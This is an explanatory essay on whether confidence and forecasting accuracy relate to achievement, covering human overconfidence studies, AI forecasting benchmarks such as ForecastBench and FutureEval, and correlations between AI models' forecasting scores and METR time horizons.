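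The Center for Retirement Research's *Confidence Key to Retirement Planning* describes research by Parker that seems to show the opposite, because it defines overconfidence differently. Overconfidence usually means the gap between what people think they know and what they do know. Suppose Dan and Eve are both 80% confident in their answers, but Dan gets 80% right and Eve gets 50% right. Eve is overconfident and may save badly, but the reason could be that she knows less. Parker compared people with equal knowledge, such as Eve and someone who also got half the answers right but was only 50% confident. Among people who know the same amount, extra confidence may encourage planning for retirement. Both findings could be true if knowledge helps people choose a good plan and confidence helps them start.

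### When overconfidence helps people act

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes two mindsets that may explain this pattern. People in a *deliberative* mindset are weighing whether to pursue a goal, while people in an *implemental* mindset have chosen a goal and are planning how to reach it. Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989) put people into one mindset or the other, then asked them to judge how much control they had over a light that their actions did not affect. When the light came on often, people in the implemental mindset greatly overestimated their control, and people in the deliberative mindset judged it more accurately.

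Armor and Taylor (2003) tested whether this optimism carries over into performance. Students in an implemental mindset expected to do better on a scavenger hunt than students in a deliberative one, and did. Their higher expectations seemed to account for some of the difference. But thinking about how to carry out a task also helps people prepare for it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate optimism from planning. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) had also found that the implemental mindset makes people more optimistic, but the evidence for an effect on performance comes mainly from the scavenger hunt, and no large independent replication seems to have followed.

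If the result is right, people may benefit from accuracy when they choose a goal and from optimism once they are committed to it. Optimism about one's own efforts also differs from optimism about the weather or the national economy because it can change the outcome. A student who expects to find every item on the list may search harder and find more of them, which would make the forecast more accurate.

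*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) looked for a similar benefit in large American companies. It identified overconfident chief executives partly from their share options. Executives' wealth already depends heavily on their company, so cashing in valuable options as soon as possible is usually prudent, and holding on to them suggests unusual faith in the company. Between 1993 and 2003, companies led by overconfident executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations for each research dollar, although the greater success appeared only in innovative industries. Galasso and Simcoe (2011) found a similar relationship in an earlier sample.

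Some of these executives may have kept their options because they knew the company had good projects, not because they were overconfident. Patents are also only a step towards profit, and the same companies had more volatile share prices.

Still, inflated confidence plausibly helps cautious managers make better decisions. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in $40 million. It earns $2 million on average, so the shareholders should want it, but a manager who would lose their job if it failed may refuse. A manager who wrongly believes the chance is 60% may go ahead, because the false belief offsets their excessive caution. A manager with accurate beliefs and better incentives would also go ahead, and would turn down bad projects.

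Overconfidence can also make decisions worse. *The problem with confidence* describes experiments in which more confident people acted more decisively without being more accurate. They caused more damage in a firefighting simulation and more patient deaths in a medical simulation.

### Too many entrants and a few visible winners

Camerer and Lovallo (1999) showed in a laboratory how overconfidence can cost people money. Players decided whether to enter a market with a limited number of winning places. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants lost money as a group once there were more than five losers. The experimenters ranked entrants at random in some rounds and by their scores on a test of skill in others. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, and average earnings fell. Entry was heaviest among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill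 would matter. They seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers were also confident.

Excess entry does not happen in every contest. Moore and Cain (2007) found that far more people entered when the test was easy than when it was hard. People tend to overlook that their rivals will also find an easy test easy and a hard test hard. Excess entry is therefore most likely in businesses that look simple from outside.

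The same process can make overconfidence look like the cause of success. Suppose there are 1,000 overconfident people and 1,000 well-calibrated people, and each can start a business that earns $500,000 if it succeeds and loses $100,000 if it fails. Most of the overconfident people start one, including many with poor prospects, while the calibrated people do so only if their prospects are good.

| | Overconfident | Well calibrated |
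|---|---|---|
| People who enter | 800 | 100 |
| Chance of success for each entrant | 10% | 30% |
| Winners | 80 | 30 |
| Average result across all 1,000 people | −$32,000 | +$8,000 |

On average, the overconfident group lost $32,000 per person, while the calibrated group made money. A journalist who interviewed only the 110 winners would miss this, because the interviews would leave out the 720 overconfident people who failed. The journalist would find that 73% of the winners were overconfident and might conclude that founders need to ignore the odds.

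A fair comparison therefore has to include people who failed and people who never entered. Camerer and Lovallo could make one because they recorded what every player earned. The studies of chief executives leave out managers whose risky decisions ended their careers before they reached the top. Confident executives may still produce more patents than other executives, but these studies can't show that overconfidence is a good strategy for someone starting out. Bloom and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting closures in their survival and employment figures, but their profit growth figures cover only the firms that survived.

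### What people can reveal about the separation

Forecasting skill and achievement are probably related in people and firms, but the relationship looks weak. The firm studies mostly link accuracy with better results, but the effects are either small or hard to separate from those of good management. The research on decision-making competence finds modest links with life outcomes but provides little evidence about forecasting. Without a study that measures both forecasting skill and achievement in the same people, nobody can reliably estimate the correlation.

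There is better evidence that an accurate forecast may not be enough for a single person or firm to succeed. People can know the odds and still fail to act because they are timid, uncommitted or badly rewarded, and a mistaken belief can sometimes make up for such a weakness. This is a reason to fix the weakness where possible rather than rely on the mistaken belief, because the Japanese companies lost money from errors in both directions.

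Studies of people provide very little evidence about whether engineers could build a predictor without goals, or whether such a predictor would remain without them. Even the best forecasters in these studies had goals, so a weak correlation between accuracy and achievement would not show that either ability can exist without the other.

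## Measuring forecasting skill in AI systems

Engineers can remove one part of an AI forecaster and measure how much accuracy drops, which nobody can do with a person. This can show whether good predictions depend on abilities that agents also use, such as choosing what to look up. But an AI system is harder to test fairly than a person, because its training data may contain the answer.

### Keeping answers out of the test

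Suppose someone asks a language model in December to forecast an election held in November. The model may have learned the result from its training data, or it may find the result on a web page updated since the election. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *parametric leakage* and the second *feature leakage*.

The safest defence is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock works with, does this with ForecastBench, a benchmark that poses 500 new questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how the institute chooses them. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from public statistics and records. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a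 month later. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties over four months.

Testing on live questions is slow, since a developer who changes a forecaster may wait months to learn whether the change helped. The alternative is a *backtest*, in which researchers ask the model about past events that happened after its training data ends, and let it search only material from before the forecast date. A search engine's date filter isn't enough to enforce this limit, because a page at an old web address may contain text added later.

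*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABENCH, a backtest with 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Its forecasters can search about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before that date. They can also search the live web, but a second language model filters each page first and withholds it if any of the text might be from after 1 July. This filter is given neither the question nor the answer. The filter in an earlier backtest had been given the answers, and it blocked a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right. The FABENCH filter withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 decisions more carefully, it found later information in 14 pages that it had let through.

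*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used similar filters on older ForecastBench questions. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. Even this small leak matters, because one page that reveals the outcome is enough to invalidate a question.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. If researchers write questions from news reports of what happened, the wording may reveal the outcome. Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the selected questions in one such dataset contained the answer before editing. FABENCH mostly avoids this by taking events from calendars and news that predate the forecast date, although its makers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

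### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench has a further problem, because its superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and most of the AI systems answered later ones. A raw Brier score would reward whoever got the easier set. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If a forecaster gives an event 70%, the market gives it 60%, and it happens, the adjusted score is

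(0.7 − 1)² − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07.

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from how well all forecasters did on it.

Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) recalculated the market scores from the institute's published data. On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. The method is fair only if beating the market is equally hard on easy and difficult questions, but Dominus found that forecasters as a group do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Correcting for this would barely change the superforecasters' score, so the comparison still holds.

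The institute now publishes results as a *Brier Index*, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. To convert an adjusted score to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, which changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Readers can therefore compare index figures only if they come from the same day.

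### How close AI systems are to the best people

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters did better, scoring 0.081. The typical member of the public ranked 22nd, whereas a year earlier only superforecasters had ranked higher. Bastani and colleagues fitted a linear trend to the scores of successive models and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

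The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41 when tested against the superforecasters. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy.

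Better evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. One team is made up of ten professional forecasters, and the other of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that no bot is chosen for being lucky on the shared questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the professionals gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

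| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then closed nearly the whole gap with the professionals by the next comparison. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring result is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Even a 4.9-point lead would be about a quarter of the professionals' lead in 2025.

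The best individual human forecasters still have an edge over bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A bot team can match a human team even when its members rank lower, because combining forecasts cancels some of their separate errors. Individual rankings on about a hundred questions also involve a lot of luck.

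Bots have also done well in open competition. In August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### Objections to the comparison with superforecasters

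Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, points out that the superforecasters answered many questions, once each, under time pressure and without working in teams. About eight of them answered each question, whereas the company uses at least sixteen for even a basic client job. Since then, AI developers have been able to study the types of dataset questions and the sources used to resolve them. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that AI systems keep improving while the human scores have not been updated since 2024.

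The institute accepts much of this. It says that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published results by early December.

The objections are reasonable, and they probably mean that ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do at their best. The Good Judgment Project's research on teams and updating supports that view. The objections apply less to FutureEval, where the professionals make new forecasts each season. In July, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests as one area where people still led by a large margin, but that margin was nearly zero in both 2026 seasons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, and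 bot makers have one in machines.

Superforecasters working in their normal way can still do very well. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican wins, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and one correct judgement about the national mood could have improved several forecasts. The comparison also includes no AI system.

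### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts were due. An AI system with no forecasting skill can therefore score well on these questions by copying the prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

The institute also runs its own test models with and without the market prices. Dominus calculates that they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without prices, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with them. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. So most of these models' apparent skill on market questions came from the prices, and their own adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse.

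By the same method, 442 of the 527 entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since some of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beats the price when tested without this correction, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score on much of the same data.

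The superforecasters had the prices too, and some mentioned the price when they explained their forecasts. Copying therefore doesn't make the comparison unfair to people, but it does make a tie weaker evidence of equal skill. If two forecasters both start from a good price and make small changes, they will get similar scores even if one would be much better without it.

Murphy compared four AI systems with a formula that uses no language model, just the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. On 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, the formula scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Only Murphy's own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), did significantly better, with 73.3. Cassi's version at the time scored 70.8, which could be luck, and neither xAI's Grok 4.20 nor a system called Foresight-32B clearly beat the formula. Murphy ran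 BLF afterwards on a newer model, which gave it some advantages over the others, which had forecast live. Even with these advantages, BLF's clear gains came from dataset questions. Its 2.3-point lead over the crowd on market questions was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues hid prediction-market websites from the forecasters in FABENCH so that they could not copy market prices. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the leading systems did about as well as the market. The sample is small, but the result suggests that by 2026 the best systems could match the crowd's accuracy using other sources.

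### Inside an AI forecaster

The top systems consist of a scaffold around one or more language models. The institute outlines how Cassi's system works. A FutureEval question about whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026 can illustrate the steps.

The system first breaks the question into smaller ones, which might include whether the company had hired banks, whether its executives had mentioned a date, and how long other companies took between hiring banks and filing. It turns these into search queries, collects recent documents, and discards outdated or irrelevant material, such as an article about another company's listing. Several models then read what remains, and each gives a probability with reasons. Finally, another language model reviews their reasoning and produces a single forecast.

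BLF leaves more of the process to the model. At each step, the model receives its findings so far and chooses its next action, such as searching the web, checking a share-price database or submitting an answer. It also rewrites a short summary of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It must answer within ten steps. The software runs this process five times and averages the results.

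### The contribution of search

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the FABENCH questions with and without search. The table gives the Brier Index for five of them.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 |

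Search helped all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. That is a large share of their skill, because a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 points. Without search, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 17% lower than that forecaster's, and with search it was 31% lower. Without search, every model did worse than Polymarket on the questions that both forecast. Two other models, which do not search and which their developers trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities, scored close to 50.

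Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain. Searching only the archive of old news, which cannot contain later information, produced about four fifths of it.

Across the eight models, the gain from search was more closely related to how much a model read than to how accurately it forecast without search. The number of pages read per question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the gain, while accuracy without search had a correlation of only 0.24. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question, and three others overtook it with search. Its limited reading is a plausible explanation, but eight models are too few to establish that reading more would have helped it.

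Search can also make forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the models' average score on it was worse than the score for a 50% forecast. Search turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, and 76 questions were failures with or without it. In one case, several models relied on a specific launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, they found how long one coin took to produce and applied that figure to a different coin. On geopolitics questions, search helped little or not at all on average, perhaps because the available articles were mostly other people's predictions.

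### The contribution of repeated attempts

A language model can give different answers to the same question, partly because it may search for different things each time. On one question, the five BLF runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging such answers improves the Brier score for a simple mathematical reason. If *K* attempts give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ with average *m*, and the outcome is *o*, then

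(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² − variance of the *p*ᵢ.

Suppose two attempts at a forecast give 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging the forecasts therefore never gives a larger squared error than the attempts have on average, and it helps more when the attempts disagree more. If their standard deviation is 20 points, averaging reduces the squared error by 0.04, twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

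Murphy found that accuracy rose with the number of runs. BLF's written summary improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear effect with GPT-5.4. On market questions, separate runs of the two Gemini models also agreed more closely when they kept a summary, so it may have steadied the models' judgement. Murphy suggests that it may also have led to better searches, but did not test this. In early trials, asking another language model to combine the runs worked worse than averaging them. Cassi also uses a language model to combine runs, but its version may work better than the one in those trials.

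Adding forecasters to a team helps only if they are good. In the spring FutureEval tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### How agentic the best predictors are

A system like BLF is an agent by the definition used here, because it chooses each search for the information it expects to find. It also plans over several steps and decides when to stop. However, its range of actions is narrow. It can read, calculate and submit an answer, and none of these is meant to change the event it is forecasting. Xu and colleagues also treat the agency of forecasters as a matter of degree. A model that reads a question and answers it in one step is at the bottom of their scale, and systems that research freely on the open web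 are near the top.

It is less clear that accuracy requires the model to choose its own actions. Wang and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without search, so the gain could come from having recent news, whether or not the model chose it. Averaging several attempts doesn't require the model to choose anything. A fairer test would be to give one model the articles that another had chosen and check whether it forecasts equally well.

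Metaculus runs a set of simple bots that come close to this test. For each question, the software fetches a summary of the news and gives it to a model with a fixed prompt, so the model doesn't choose what it reads. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next one. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. The winner ran several research tools at once, some of which carry out long searches of their own. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* also concludes that the design of the scaffold makes a much larger difference when everyone uses the best models. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers who build elaborate scaffolds may also be more skilled in other ways. But the most accurate predictors now available use agentic parts, and anyone who builds a predictor without them will probably have to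 supply the research some other way or accept lower accuracy.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who score well on ordinary questions do not forecast every subject well. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The seven Millennium Problems are mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved before then.

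The forecast failed within months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

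Other forecasters had also expected such results much later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

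One surprise does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because a single mistaken belief about the pace of AI would affect them all. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. Simple extrapolation has also worked for some aspects of AI progress. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues used a straight line to predict when AI would reach parity on ForecastBench, and their date was only a few months too late. They had two years of scores to work from, while there was no similar record for Millennium Problems because no AI had ever solved one.

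Habits that make forecasters accurate elsewhere may mislead them here. The prompt for the simple Metaculus bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound for most elections and wars, but a forecaster who followed it would expect a problem unsolved for more than a century to stay unsolved this year. Searching for expert opinion would not have helped much either, because most of what was available in early 2026 pointed to the 2030s. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on a question about a film's opening weekend, where every published estimate was too high and the models that looked them up were also wrong.

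## Comparing forecasting and agentic scores across AI models

The best AI forecasters choose what to search for and what to read, but a model that does this well may still be poor at fixing software or running an experiment. Testing many models on both forecasting and agentic tasks would show directly whether the same ones do well at both. This is far easier than the equivalent study of people, which would require following their careers for ten years.

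### What agentic tests measure

An agentic test gives a model a goal, some tools and an environment that responds to its actions, and then checks the result. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses four such tests. In one, SWE-bench Verified, the model receives the code of a real software project and a user's description of a fault. It has to find the relevant code and change it so that the program passes a set of tests. In another, GAIA, the model answers questions that require it to browse the web and combine what it finds.

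The nonprofit METR evaluates AI models by their *50% time horizon*, which is easier to interpret than a percentage score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.

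OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons are the task lengths at which the model is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The curve used to estimate them assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5's odds fall from 4 to 1 at 25 minutes to even at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about 2.45 doublings, so the factor is about 0.57. One more doubling, to about four and a half hours, gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of success.

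The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

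METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR added the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

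*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement tasks than at coding.

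The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. By January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would mostly shift all the models' horizons together, so it matters less for ranking the models.

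### Agents on real research

Agents score lower on real work, and their results vary more by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on models in training, but failed at 75% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

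Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with estimates based on METR's tests. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers, while an employee's request may depend on months of earlier work. Agentic capability is therefore hard to reduce to one number, and how strongly it correlates with forecasting could depend on the kind of task.

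*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so no model gained an advantage by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Choosing a good experiment requires predicting what each option is likely to reveal, so this skill probably overlaps with forecasting more than software repair does.

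AI did less well on METR's tests of judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Perhaps models choose well when they can measure the results of an experiment, but less well when success depends on what colleagues will find useful.

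### Computing the correlation

A researcher lists the models that have both a ForecastBench score and an agentic score, ranks them on each test, and calculates a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks are safer than raw time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

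The list is hard to compile because METR doesn't test every model, and many of the top ForecastBench entries are scaffolds that combine several models. Wang and colleagues' FABENCH scores can illustrate the arithmetic, because the same models answered the same questions. Forecasting without search is close to pure prediction, while adding search also requires several steps of research. The table ranks the five models whose scores appeared earlier.

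| Model | Rank without search | Rank with search | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For *n* models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

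A correlation of 0.7 across only five models is weak evidence of a relationship. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of them give a correlation of at least 0.7, so chance alone would produce such a result about 12% of the time. Without Qwen, which came last on both measures, the correlation is only 0.4. Search is also a small part of agentic capability, so we could infer little about software repair from these scores even if the correlation were reliable.

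The next step is to hold general capability constant, because a model that is better at nearly everything will do well on both tests. Let *r*(*F*,*A*) be the correlation between forecasting and agentic scores, and *r*(*F*,*G*) and *r*(*A*,*G*) their correlations with a broad test of general capability. The correlation that remains, called the *partial correlation*, is

(*r*(*F*,*A*) − *r*(*F*,*G*) × *r*(*A*,*G*)) / √((1 − *r*(*F*,*G*)²)(1 − *r*(*A*,*G*)²)).

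Suppose forecasting and agentic scores each correlate at 0.9 with general capability. They would correlate at 0.81 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. If the observed correlation is 0.85, the partial correlation controlling for general capability is 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21. If the observed correlation is 0.75, the partial correlation is −0.32. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.95, so we could not tell from the data whether the partial correlation is positive.

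The ordinary correlation is relevant to someone who plans to get a better predictor by training a larger general model, because general capability will probably improve the model's agentic skills too. The partial correlation is more relevant to someone who wants to train forecasting specifically without changing the model's other skills.

### How shared growth and narrow samples mislead

Models improve so quickly that almost any two skills will correlate across several years of releases. The table lists some models that set records on METR's test. The horizons for the first three come from tdo, and those for the last two come from Cotra. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable.

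| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The rank correlation between date and horizon is exactly 1 because each model on the list set a new record. If forecasting accuracy had also improved with each model, it too would have a rank correlation of 1 with the horizon, as would anything else that rose over the same months, such as spending on computer chips. The partial correlation would be impossible to calculate, because the formula would divide by zero.

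A rank correlation also doesn't measure how fast each skill improves. The research group Epoch AI finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Forecasting could improve slowly while coding improved very fast, and the models would still rank in the same order on both. A better comparison uses models released within a few months of each other.

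However, models of similar age often have similar ability, which hides real relationships. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.8 across all models, and a researcher picks a group whose scores on one of the tests vary only a quarter as much. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is constant, the expected correlation in that group is

0.8 × 0.25 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²) = 0.32.

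Scaffolds can make forecasting and agentic ability look more or less closely related than they are. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of tasks and picks one that suits the model. A company may have spent months on a model's coding scaffold, while the model's forecasting score may come from a simple prompt. If a company builds good scaffolds for both forecasting and agentic tasks, its models will look good at both.

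Forecasts take weeks or months to resolve, so a newer model can lead an agentic test before it has a reliable forecasting score. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, while GPT-5 had the longest time horizon of the models METR had tested. This difference may reflect timing rather than a separation between forecasting and agency.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Song and colleagues tested whether questions that a model answers in one go, which cost less to run, could replace agentic tests. They used 14 models and about 60,000 questions from 19 non-agentic tests of skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. For each agentic test, they picked the 100 questions that seemed most informative, fitted an equation to 13 models and used it to predict the score of the fourteenth, leaving out each model in turn. The predicted and actual rankings correlated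 at 0.81 on average, with a range of 0.67 to 0.89 across the agentic tests.

Agentic scores are therefore substantially related to what models can do in a single answer. But the result is weak evidence about which skills matter. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it tested visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the best models most sharply. The questions may predict SWE-bench scores simply because they measure general capability, as a vocabulary test might predict which students will do well in chemistry. None of the 19 tests measures how well models forecast real events.

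The correlations also depend on a step in the analysis that resamples the tasks in each agentic test many times to account for noise in the scores. Without that step, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.67 to 0.39, and the average correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

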